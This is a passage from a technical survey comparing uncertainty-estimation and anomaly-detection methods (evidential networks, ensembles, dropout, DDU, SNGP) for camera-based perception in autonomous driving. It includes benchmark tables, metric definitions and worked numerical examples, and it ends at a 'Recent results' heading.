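For the same prediction $\gamma$, both rows give every measured distance the same likelihood, so their main loss is equal. The penalty is lower for the second row whenever the prediction has any error. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which Meinert and others also dispute the method's epistemic uncertainty, on theoretical and experimental grounds.

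### Posterior Networks

A classifier that outputs evidence directly can give any amount of it for an input unlike the training data. Charpentier and colleagues proposed Posterior Networks to prevent this by tying evidence to feature density. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, give the formula as

$$e_c(x) = N_c\; p(z \mid c)$$

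where $N_c$ is the number of training examples of class $c$ and $p(z \mid c)$ is the density of that class at the feature vector $z$. A normalizing flow for each class provides the density by transforming a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through a series of reversible steps.

In the two-dimensional example used for DDU, suppose there are 1,000 training examples each of pedestrians and cyclists, with Gaussian densities in place of the flows. The clear cyclist at (2, 0) gets evidence of about 159 for cyclist and almost none for pedestrian, so $u$ is 0.01. The blurred figure at (0, 0) gets about 22 for each class, so $u$ is 0.04. The deer at (5, 5) gets almost no evidence for either class, so $u$ is close to 1. As with DDU, the method detects the deer only if its features differ from those of the trained classes.

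DDU fits its densities after training, whereas a Posterior Network trains its flows together with the rest of the network. Postels and colleagues found this joint training too unstable to extend the method to semantic segmentation. The flows required a feature space of at most ten dimensions, which was too small even for CIFAR-100. Accuracy there was 52.0%, compared with 61.0% for an ordinary softmax network. Shen and colleagues found that density-based versions could perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions. In their tests on real images, these versions had no clear advantage over networks that output evidence directly.

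### Why labels do not determine the second-order distribution

The main theoretical objection is that class labels contain too little information to train a second-order distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, compare this task with ordinary classification. If 70 of 100 similar figures are pedestrians, their labels support a probability of about 0.7. Estimating a distribution over this probability in the same way would require a sample of probabilities, such as 0.65, 0.70 and 0.74. No such sample can exist, because the true probability for a given input is a single fixed number.

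A coin toss shows what happens when training relies on labels alone. For common losses, the average loss over a range of probabilities is never lower than the loss at their mean. A network that minimises this average will therefore concentrate its predicted distribution on a single probability. Its prediction of 0.7 would be as certain after seven heads in ten tosses as after 7,000 in 10,000.

Methods such as Posterior Networks avoid this by adding a regulariser with weight $\lambda$ that rewards a spread-out distribution. The spread then depends on $\lambda$. It also depends on the coin's bias, because concentrating the distribution reduces the loss less for a fair coin than for a heavily biased one.

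Shen and colleagues calculate the result exactly for several methods, including Posterior Networks. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, training leads to

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$. With three classes, every familiar input gets $u = 0.23$ if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $u = 0.03$ if $\lambda$ is 0.01. The number of training examples does not appear in the result, although epistemic uncertainty should by definition fall as data accumulate. The factor $N_c$ in a Posterior Network does not solve this, since training can change the densities to reach the same target.

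Their experiments agreed with the calculation. As they trained evidential networks on more images, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, though it should depend only on the data. The theorem also gives a fixed target for Sensoy and colleagues' squared loss, but no simple formula for it. The theorem assumes a penalty on all evidence, whereas the original method penalises only misleading evidence.

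The earlier proofs by Bengs and colleagues are less secure. Shen and colleagues point out that the proofs assign zero entropy to a distribution concentrated on a single point, when the correct value for a continuous distribution is minus infinity. In Bengs and colleagues' own simulation of a fair coin, uncertainty did fall with more data. With $\lambda = 1$, it fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, on a scale where 9.97 means complete uncertainty. With $\lambda = 10$, it fell from 9.96 to 4.87 over the same range, and with $\lambda = 0.00001$, it was already zero after ten tosses. The simulation is good evidence that $\lambda$ controls the reported uncertainty, but weak evidence that the uncertainty fails to shrink.

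*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) examined whether a different loss could help and concluded that there seems to be no meaningful loss that rewards a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Jürgens and colleagues instead defined a reference distribution that a faithful method should estimate. Across classification, regression and count data, they found that evidential methods did not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

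### The case for using the score as a ranking

Defenders of evidential networks usually argue that a score can be useful even if its absolute value isn't meaningful. For OOD detection, it only has to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge this and note that most researchers use evidential scores for such tasks without interpreting the numbers further. Shen and colleagues also accept evidential networks as efficient OOD detectors.

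In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the setting that ranked inputs best also made the uncertainty values least informative about familiar images. Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 improved the average AUROC for OOD detection, but at the lowest value their formula gives every familiar image an uncertainty of only 0.001, whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

Engineers would therefore have to recheck a car's alarm threshold whenever they changed $\lambda$ or retrained the network, and a planner could not treat $u = 0.14$ as a 14% chance of error. The ranking may also be wrong, because most of these losses do not specify how much evidence the network should assign to a deer. Prior Networks, another evidential method, address this by training on a separate set of unfamiliar images with a target of no evidence, but this brought no clear advantage in Shen and colleagues' tests.

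Shen and colleagues propose distilling an ensemble into an evidential network. They train the ensemble members on different random subsets of the data, and the evidential network learns to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread provides a training target for the second-order distribution, and the reported epistemic uncertainty behaved as it should. The method was among the best at both OOD detection and error detection.

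Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, added evidential learning to a segmentation network built on SAM2, a large pretrained image model. Segmentation accuracy fell drastically when one output layer had to provide both the classes and the evidence, so they used a separate output layer for each. The evidential version still performed worst of the five they compared on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Separating the layers also weakens the original idea, because the evidence no longer determines the class prediction whose uncertainty it is meant to measure.

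## Ensembles and single-pass methods compared under shift

Researchers have compared ensembles and single-pass methods on calibration, OOD detection and error detection, and the ranking of the methods depends on the task.

### Calibration on increasingly distorted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on increasingly distorted images. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The methods included plain softmax, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles of ten networks.

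Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortion grew. Calibration errors were similarly low under weak distortion, but under strong distortion the ensembles had the lowest calibration errors and the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling still improved on plain softmax under strong distortion, but its calibration error rose steeply, and ensembles and dropout tended to do better. On CIFAR-10, adding networks to the ensemble continued to help up to 50, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

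Variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, outperformed ensembles and every other method tested on strongly rotated handwritten digits, although it was the least accurate method on upright ones.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensembles did better simply because they were bigger. Networks with twice as many filters per layer were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong distortion, but they had only about four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many. Abe and colleagues, by contrast, matched an ensemble with one wider network, which they chose because it performed as well as the ensemble on ordinary images. The two results are compatible if width helps under shift only when it also improves ordinary performance.

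The study predates DUQ, SNGP and DDU. It tried Gaussian processes too, but found them hard to train on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### Telling one image collection from another

Mukhoti and colleagues compared these single-pass methods with an ensemble of five networks on OOD detection. The table gives AUROC for Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

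| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

On all three collections, DDU stayed close to the ensemble and DUQ did worse than plain softmax. House numbers are the easiest collection for every method and the least like an unknown object in a street. DDU's advantage over softmax entropy shrank from 0.035 on house numbers to 0.019 on CIFAR-100.

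All the methods were weak on ImageNet-O, the collection of images selected because classifiers make confident errors on them. With a ResNet-50, DDU reached an AUROC of 0.594, while an ensemble of three reached 0.555 with mutual information and 0.512 with total entropy. DDU reached 0.632 with a wider residual network but only 0.517 with VGG-16, where the ensemble reached 0.566 with mutual information.

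Mukhoti and colleagues also used the scores to choose which images to label next, which matters to a car maker with far more recorded driving than it can annotate. One pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, so a score that is high for ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones wastes labels. A network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labelled images when they were chosen by DDU's density, but never got much above 50% when they were chosen by softmax entropy. The gap was smaller on a pool of ordinary digits: reaching 90% accuracy took 160 labels with DDU, 155 with the mutual information of three networks and 245 with softmax entropy.

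A further test used a mix of ordinary and distorted CIFAR-10 images and measured how well each score separated the two. DDU did better than the other single-pass methods. A distorted image counted as a positive case even if the network still classified it correctly.

### Ranking errors on the same distorted images

Postels and colleagues used distorted CIFAR images to ask how well a score separates wrong predictions from right ones. They report AUROC and the relative lift score mentioned earlier. To calculate the latter, sort the $N$ predictions from most to least certain and let $F_i$ be the accuracy among the first $i$. If $F$ is the accuracy over all of them, which is also what a random order would give on average, the area under the lift curve is

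$$\mathrm{AULC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{F_i}{F} - 1$$

The relative score divides this by the value for a perfect order, in which every right prediction comes before every wrong one.

If a network makes four predictions and gets three right, $F = 0.75$. In a perfect order the wrong prediction comes last, the running accuracies are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and the area is 0.25. If the wrong prediction comes third, the accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, which gives an area of 0.14 and a relative score of 0.56. If it comes first, the relative score is −1.44. Moving the error from third place to first lowers the score much more than moving it from fourth to third. The score is a rescaled variant of the risk-coverage area, and it gives confident errors the same heavy weight that Traub and colleagues criticise.

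Postels and colleagues used ResNet-50s and 15 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. For each kind, they pooled the clean images with the distorted images at all five strengths before calculating the scores, then averaged the scores over the 15 kinds and five training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 lift | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
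| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| Posterior Network | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not train | did not train |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

Dropout and ensembles performed best, and SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy in all four columns. DDU came last in all four. The pooling should have helped DDU, since errors are more common among the heavily distorted images and a score that only detects distortion would still pick out some of them.

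### Simulated dusk and rain

The same researchers then moved to semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel and the score has to rank pixels. One test applied the usual distortions to Cityscapes. The other, CARLA-C, used images generated with the driving simulator CARLA. The training images came from four virtual towns with the sun overhead. In the test images, the sun sank in small steps to 5 degrees below the horizon, and rain increased in four steps.

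| Method | Cityscapes-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C lift | CARLA-C AUROC | CARLA-C lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On CARLA-C, SNGP scores slightly below softmax entropy on both measures (0.853 against 0.854 and 0.813 against 0.818), although Postels and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms softmax entropy, including on this dataset. The gaps are too small to show that softmax entropy is better, but they give no evidence that SNGP improves on it. The ensemble's lead is also less clear than Postels and colleagues suggest, because softmax entropy has the highest lift score on CARLA-C. Dropout, the best method on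 Cityscapes-C, falls below softmax entropy in simulated dusk and rain.

On undistorted images, all six methods segmented about equally well. Their mean intersection over union (mIoU) ranged from 0.503 to 0.525 on Cityscapes and from 0.408 to 0.428 on CARLA. For each class, this metric divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either covers, then averages over the classes. DDU's low AUROC therefore comes from its score, not from a failure to learn the task. But these networks were weak by current standards, as newer ones reach an mIoU above 0.8 on Cityscapes.

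### Why density ranks errors badly

With an AUROC of 0.467, DDU's density was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones. Postels and colleagues attribute this to density not taking the prediction into account. Density measures how common a feature vector is, and the vector contains much information that has no bearing on whether the predicted label is correct.

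An invented scene of 100 pixels at dusk shows how the AUROC can fall below 0.5. Fifty pixels show wet road, which the network labels correctly even though it looks unlike the training data. Ten lie on the blurred outline of a pedestrian, where the features are familiar but ambiguous, and the network mislabels them. The other 40 show ordinary pavement, which it labels correctly. Density ranks the wet road as most uncertain, the outline next and the pavement last. Each wrong pixel therefore ranks above only 40 of the 90 right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.44. Softmax entropy would be highest on the outline, so its AUROC could reach 1. Density would be the better score for detecting that the scene had changed, because it picks out the wet road.

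The test is not entirely fair to DDU as Mukhoti and colleagues designed it. They use density only to decide whether an input is familiar, and use softmax entropy to find errors on familiar inputs. In the invented scene, the complete method would first reject the wet road and then flag the pedestrian's outline for its high entropy. It would catch all ten errors, but it would also discard 50 correct pixels, including most of the surface the car has to drive on. The two-step design therefore helps most when unfamiliar inputs are rare and usually misclassified, as with a new kind of object. It helps less at dusk, when the whole image is unfamiliar but much of it is still classified correctly.

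Part of the poor result may also come from the implementation, since Postels and colleagues' DDU networks were unusually weak at OOD detection too.

### Errors on real roads

A separate group, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024), found much the same with real images in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*. They trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes and tested them on more than 700 images they had labelled from London, the New Forest (a rural area of southern England) and the Scottish Highlands. They also tested on KITTI, another German dataset, and BDD, from the United States. Any label the network gave to an object outside the Cityscapes classes, such as a horse, counted as an error.

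The table gives AUROC for error detection. The row for a Gaussian mixture is a single-pass method of DDU's type.

| Score | London | New Forest | Scotland | KITTI | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.785 | 0.706 |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 0.845 | 0.758 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.815 | 0.801 |
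| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.641 |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0.483 | 0.565 | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| γ-SSL (uses unlabelled local images) | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.888 | 0.835 |

The Gaussian mixture was at or near chance almost everywhere, so the CARLA-C result is less likely to be due only to one implementation. More surprisingly, the ensemble lost to softmax confidence at all three British sites, though it won on KITTI and BDD, and ten members did slightly worse than five. The softmax baseline had a tuned temperature, which may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that members trained on the same narrow data make the same mistakes. The ensemble's mutual information did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.551 in London, as expected if the members often agreed on wrong labels.

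When Williams and colleagues trained on BDD instead of Cityscapes, AUROC in Scotland rose from 0.629 to 0.862 for the ensemble and from 0.674 to 0.810 for softmax confidence. In this case, the choice of training data mattered more than the choice between an ensemble and a single network. The Gaussian mixture's AUROC fell to 0.398.

The last row of the table is the researchers' own method, γ-SSL, which also needs only one pass. During training, it crops and recolours an unlabelled image to make two versions, then finds the pixels where the network assigns the same class to both. If 70% of the pixels match, for example, it sets a threshold $\gamma$ so that the 70% of pixels whose features are most similar to the average features of some class count as certain. It then trains the network to give consistent predictions for the two versions at the certain pixels only, which pulls their features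 closer to the class averages and away from the features of the uncertain pixels.

These results are not directly comparable, because γ-SSL was trained on unlabelled images from the area where it was tested and the other methods were not. A company that already drives in a city can collect such images cheaply, but the approach cannot prepare a car for a place or condition that nobody has recorded.

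### Newer networks and driving benchmarks

Lafage and colleagues compared ensembles with variants that need less computation on MUAD, using U-Nets, a standard segmentation architecture. All figures except AUROC are percentages. Coverage at 5% risk is the share of pixels the network can keep while misclassifying at most 5% of those kept.

| Method | mIoU | Calibration error | Coverage at 5% risk | OOD AUROC | FPR95 |
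|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 71.6 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 0.813 | 57.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.8 | 1.5 | 94.3 | 0.832 | 49.3 |
| MIMO | 71.0 | 0.4 | 95.8 | 0.801 | 59.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.9 | 2.7 | 92.8 | 0.834 | 48.0 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.9 | 1.9 | 97.0 | 0.826 | 53.0 |
| Deep ensemble of four | 74.9 | 1.6 | 98.5 | 0.840 | 51.4 |

The deep ensemble scored best on most measures, but its calibration error was three times that of the plain network. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to the altered images used in training. Temperature scaling might correct the error on familiar data. The false-alarm rates in the last column are more discouraging for driving, because even the best method wrongly flagged 48% of the familiar pixels when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

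Ensembling brought smaller gains with large pretrained networks. In the same paper, ensembling three separately pretrained vision transformers raised the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.788 on unfamiliar photographs similar to the training classes, and from 0.908 to 0.921 on less similar ones.

Landgraf and colleagues used the same pretrained encoder throughout, taken from the smallest version of SAM2, and tested methods that change only the layers after it or the number of times the network runs. Their sub-ensemble has ten output heads on the shared encoder. Test-time augmentation feeds flipped and rescaled copies of the image to the same network and averages the results. The table gives results on ordinary Cityscapes images.

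| Method | mIoU | Calibration error | Wrong pixels marked uncertain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6% | 1.0% | 76.2% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.8% | 81.3% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 76.1% | 1.3% | 80.2% | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble, ten heads | 74.4% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 315 ms |
| Evidential network | 70.8% | 5.0% | 51.1% | 73 ms |

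A pixel counts as uncertain here if its uncertainty is above the median for that image, so about half of all pixels are always uncertain. A random score would therefore mark about 50% of the wrongly predicted pixels as uncertain, which is roughly what the evidential network achieved. The sub-ensemble's 91.7% is far above chance, but a car could not use this threshold as it stands, because it would mark half of every image as uncertain, even a clear one.

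A threshold set per image also hides any change that affects the whole scene. If fog doubled the uncertainty of every pixel, the median would double too and the same pixels would be marked. The measure therefore tests whether a method finds the worst parts of an image, but not whether it detects that the weather has turned bad.

Landgraf and colleagues repeated the test on versions of Cityscapes with artificial rain and fog, using the most severe setting of each. The table shows calibration error and the share of wrong pixels marked uncertain, both in percent.

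| Method | Rain: calibration error | Rain: wrong pixels marked | Fog: calibration error | Fog: wrong pixels marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.1 | 80.9 | 3.1 | 80.1 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.8 | 83.9 | 7.5 | 77.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.3 | 78.3 | 5.7 | 81.4 |
| Sub-ensemble | 7.1 | 83.2 | 4.8 | 89.5 |
| Evidential network | 12.2 | 75.1 | 14.3 | 67.1 |

The sub-ensemble led the plain network by 15.6 percentage points in clear weather, but by only 9.4 in fog and 2.3 in rain. Its calibration was the best of the five in clear weather but worse than the plain network's in fog and rain. Test-time augmentation had by far the lowest calibration error in rain but the second highest in fog, so choosing it based on tests in rain would have been misleading about fog.

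The plain network's mIoU fell from 76.6% in clear weather to 46.7% in rain, yet it marked a larger share of its errors in rain. A higher share in this table therefore does not mean the output is safer.

Neither Lafage and colleagues nor Landgraf and colleagues tested DUQ, SNGP or DDU. A third recent study, *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026), also omits these methods, as well as deep ensembles. It is useful because it compares 39 configurations, built from dropout, test-time augmentation and predictions for earlier video frames, with a careful baseline, the best uncertainty score that the same network could give without sampling. Smith and Ferrie used three kinds of encoder. They trained networks on Cityscapes and tested them on simulated scenes from the VIPER collection, and vice versa.

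No configuration reliably improved on the baseline across data sets and encoders. Sampling often improved the detection of images with an inserted unfamiliar object by more than 10%, even under shift. When the network also had to separate individual objects, such as two adjacent cars, the plain score was usually best at identifying images with many errors. Absolute performance collapsed under shift for all configurations. Using earlier video frames seemed to work very well for detecting new objects, but Smith and Ferrie warn that this was partly an artefact, because the inserted object was missing from all the earlier frames and so was easy to detect. A real object, such as a deer, would usually be visible in several frames.

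### Time and memory

Landgraf and colleagues' plain network needs 59 milliseconds to process one image, and in that time a car at 100 km/h travels 1.6 metres. The car travels 8.8 metres while the sub-ensemble runs and 18.2 metres during ten dropout passes. They measured these times on an A100, a data-centre processor, with Cityscapes images of about two million pixels. Even the plain network is too slow for a camera with 20 frames per second, which allows 50 milliseconds per image, so a car would need smaller images, a faster network or more specialised hardware before adding any uncertainty method.

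Ten dropout passes took 11 times as long as one plain pass, which suggests that the whole network ran each time. The paper describes only one dropout layer, in the output head, so running the encoder once and repeating only the head would probably save most of the time.

Single-pass methods need the least computation when they produce one score per image. In segmentation, a density method has to evaluate every position in the feature map. Williams and colleagues' network has 256 features at every fourth pixel in each direction. For a full-size Cityscapes image with 19 classes and a separate covariance matrix for each, evaluating them all takes about 163 billion multiplications. A covariance matrix shared by all classes, as in the Mahalanobis score, reduces this to about 9 billion. In either case the matrices take little memory, at most about 1.2 million numbers, whereas a deep ensemble of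 four needs four complete sets of weights.

The table below lists the methods' scores and computational requirements. The figure in brackets is the result for softmax or the plain network in the same test. Scores from different tests are not comparable.

| Method | Task | Score | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | OOD detection, CIFAR-10 and house numbers | AUROC 0.977 (0.944) | five networks | Mukhoti and colleagues |
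| DDU | same | AUROC 0.979 (0.944) | one pass and a density | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| DUQ | same | AUROC 0.937 (0.944) | one pass | Mukhoti and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo dropout | pixel errors, Cityscapes-C | AUROC 0.846 (0.815) | repeated passes | Postels and colleagues |
| Deep ensemble | pixel errors, CARLA-C | AUROC 0.863 (0.854) | several networks | Postels and colleagues |
| SNGP | pixel errors, CARLA-C | AUROC 0.853 (0.854) | one pass | Postels and colleagues |
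| DDU | pixel errors, CARLA-C | AUROC 0.467 (0.854) | one pass and a density per position | Postels and colleagues |
| Ensemble of five | pixel errors, Cityscapes to London | AUROC 0.630 (0.723) | five networks | Williams and colleagues |
| Ensemble of four | OOD detection, MUAD | AUROC 0.840 (0.813) | four networks | Lafage and colleagues |
| Sub-ensemble, ten heads | wrong pixels marked, Cityscapes | 91.7% (76.2%) | 315 ms (59 ms) | Landgraf and colleagues |
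| Evidential network | same | 51.1% (76.2%) | 73 ms (59 ms) | Landgraf and colleagues |

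## Unfamiliar objects and bad weather in camera and lidar perception

A car has to react to objects, so its perception software must turn millions of pixel scores, or a list of uncertain boxes, into a few alarms. A method with good AUROC over pixels can therefore still miss a crate in the car's lane.

### From pixel scores to an object alarm

A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes has to give every pixel one of 19 classes, because softmax has no option for "none of these". Williams and colleagues include a test image of a horse on a road. If the network labels the horse as something static, the car may drive on. If it labels the horse as a moving class, the tracking and prediction software may predict the animal's behavior incorrectly.

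An anomaly detector therefore adds a second output, which shows how unfamiliar each pixel is. A simple way to get from there to an alarm has four steps:

1. Compute an anomaly score for every pixel, which gives a score map.
2. Mark the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold.
3. Join neighbouring marked pixels into groups.
4. Discard groups below a minimum size and treat each remaining group as an object.

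The minimum size removes specks of noise, but it also delays the alarm for small obstacles. At 50 metres, a box 30 cm wide and high covers about 174 pixels (13.2 × 13.2) in the image from a camera with a focal length of 2,200 pixels. With a minimum of 200 pixels, the car cannot raise an alarm until the box is about 47 metres away. Braking from 100 km/h at 8 m/s² takes about 48 metres, even with no reaction time.

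Grouping pixels into objects also causes errors. Two deer that overlap in the image become one object, and a deer behind a pole may become two. The planner needs the correct grouping to determine whether an object is moving.

### What the benchmarks contain

*Fishyscapes* (2019) tests pixel scores on two sets of images. For Fishyscapes Static, the researchers overlaid objects on Cityscapes images. Fishyscapes Lost & Found uses photographs of real road hazards, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The average obstacle in its validation images covers only 0.13% of the picture, or about 2,700 of two million pixels.

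*SegmentMeIfYouCan* introduces two tasks to address the weaknesses of earlier datasets, which were either synthetic or inconsistently labelled. In RoadAnomaly21, the network must find objects of any unseen category. Unfamiliar objects make up about 14% of the pixels in its 100 images. In RoadObstacle21, the network must find any object on the road, whether or not its class was in the training data. Obstacles make up only 0.12% of the pixels in its 327 images.

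The BRAVO challenge combines unfamiliar objects with degraded images. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, distinguish semantic reliability, meaning accuracy and calibration on perturbed images, from OOD reliability, the ability to detect unknown classes. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) explains that the organisers rank entries by taking the harmonic mean of the metrics in each category, then the harmonic mean of the two results. A network that scores 0.9 on semantic reliability and 0.3 on OOD reliability gets 0.45 overall, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average, so good segmentation cannot make up for poor detection of unknown classes.

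The semantic metrics leave out pixels that nobody could label, such as those behind the brightest part of a lens flare. This is a fair way to score the networks, but a driving system still has to handle the hidden part of the road. The challenge drew nearly 100 submissions, and Vu and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining and simple architectures were important for reliability.

### How a good pixel score hides a missed obstacle

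Suppose an image contains two million familiar pixels, a deer of 9,500 pixels and a box of 500. Every deer pixel scores higher than every familiar pixel, while the box pixels score no differently from the familiar ones. The AUROC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the 10,000 unfamiliar pixels, and the deer alone makes up that 95%. No familiar pixel scores that high, so FPR95 is a perfect 0%, even though the car gets no warning of the box.

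AUROC can also be high when most of the marked pixels are false alarms. If the box is the only unfamiliar object, and a threshold marks 475 of its 500 pixels along with 1% of the familiar ones, the AUROC must be at least 0.94. But 1% of two million is 20,000, so only about 2% of the marked pixels belong to the box. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, reveals this problem because it depends on the share of marked pixels that are unfamiliar. It also depends on how common unfamiliar pixels are. A random score gets an average precision of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and about 0.3% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, so average precision results on the two datasets are not comparable.

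SegmentMeIfYouCan also counts objects. For each real obstacle, it calculates the intersection over union with the predicted groups that touch it, leaving out any part of those groups that lies on another obstacle. The result is called sIoU, and the obstacle counts as found if it exceeds a cut-off. A predicted group counts as a false alarm if too small a share of it lies on real obstacles. With $TP$ obstacles found, $FN$ missed and $FP$ false alarms,

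$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

The benchmark uses $F_1^*$, the average of $F_1$ over cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75, which counts large and small obstacles equally. In the example with the deer and the box, the detector finds one object, misses the other and raises no false alarms, so $F_1$ is 0.67 even though FPR95 is perfect.

### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest scores use the logits directly, before softmax discards their overall size. The maximum logit is the largest of them. Energy includes all $C$ classes:

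$$E = T \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c/T}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $T$ is a temperature, set to 1 below. (Some papers reverse the sign.) Low values of either score suggest an unfamiliar pixel. The table gives invented logits for car, cyclist and pedestrian.

| Pixel | Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a car | (8, 5, 4) | 0.94 | 8 | 8.07 |
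| Edge between a car and a cyclist | (8, 8, 4) | 0.50 | 8 | 8.70 |
| Unknown object | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |

The other two scores flag the unknown object but not the edge between familiar objects, whereas softmax confidence does the reverse. Such edges occur in every street scene, so using either of those two scores instead of softmax confidence could prevent many false alarms.

Neither score needs example outliers or retraining. Both assume that an unknown object produces weak evidence for all known classes. That assumption is plausible if the network detects patterns typical of those classes, as Pearce and colleagues argue, but it fails for an object that shares the patterns, such as a mannequin.

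### Training with pasted objects

Outlier exposure trains the network on examples of unfamiliar objects. Developers cut objects from an unrelated photograph collection and paste them into road scenes. They keep the usual loss on the original pixels and add a loss that rewards high uncertainty, such as a uniform softmax output, on the pasted pixels.

Training with pasted objects assumes that they represent what a car will meet, and that the network learns to recognise unfamiliar objects rather than signs of pasting, such as sharp edges or light from the wrong direction. Results on Fishyscapes Static cannot show which of these the network has learned, because the test objects are also pasted in. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that methods with outlier exposure dominate this dataset, and attributes their lead to the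 dataset being synthetic. Photographs of real obstacles provide better evidence of whether a network recognises unfamiliar objects.

### Regions that no class claims

Mask-based networks don't classify each pixel separately. They propose a fixed number of masks, each with a value $m_i(x)$ for how strongly pixel $x$ belongs to mask $i$, and a probability $p_i(c)$ that the mask shows class $c$. A mask can also have a high probability of showing no known object. A common anomaly score is

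$$A(x) = 1 - \max_c \sum_i p_i(c)\, m_i(x)$$

Suppose a road pixel has a membership of 0.98 in a mask classified as road with probability 0.97. Its largest class total is 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95, so its anomaly score is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. A pixel on a deer has a membership of 0.05 in that mask and 0.9 in another. The second mask has a probability of 0.2 for cyclist and most of the rest for "no object". The pixel's largest class total is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and its score is 0.82. As in DUQ, the class totals need not add up to 1.

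Because masks usually follow the outlines of whole objects, the score tends to be even across an object, which makes grouping easier. Mask-based methods can work with or without example outliers. Maskomaly needs no extra training, whereas Mask2Anomaly, from Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, adds an outlier loss. Both methods miss an unknown object if a mask assigns it to a known class with high confidence.

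### Recent results

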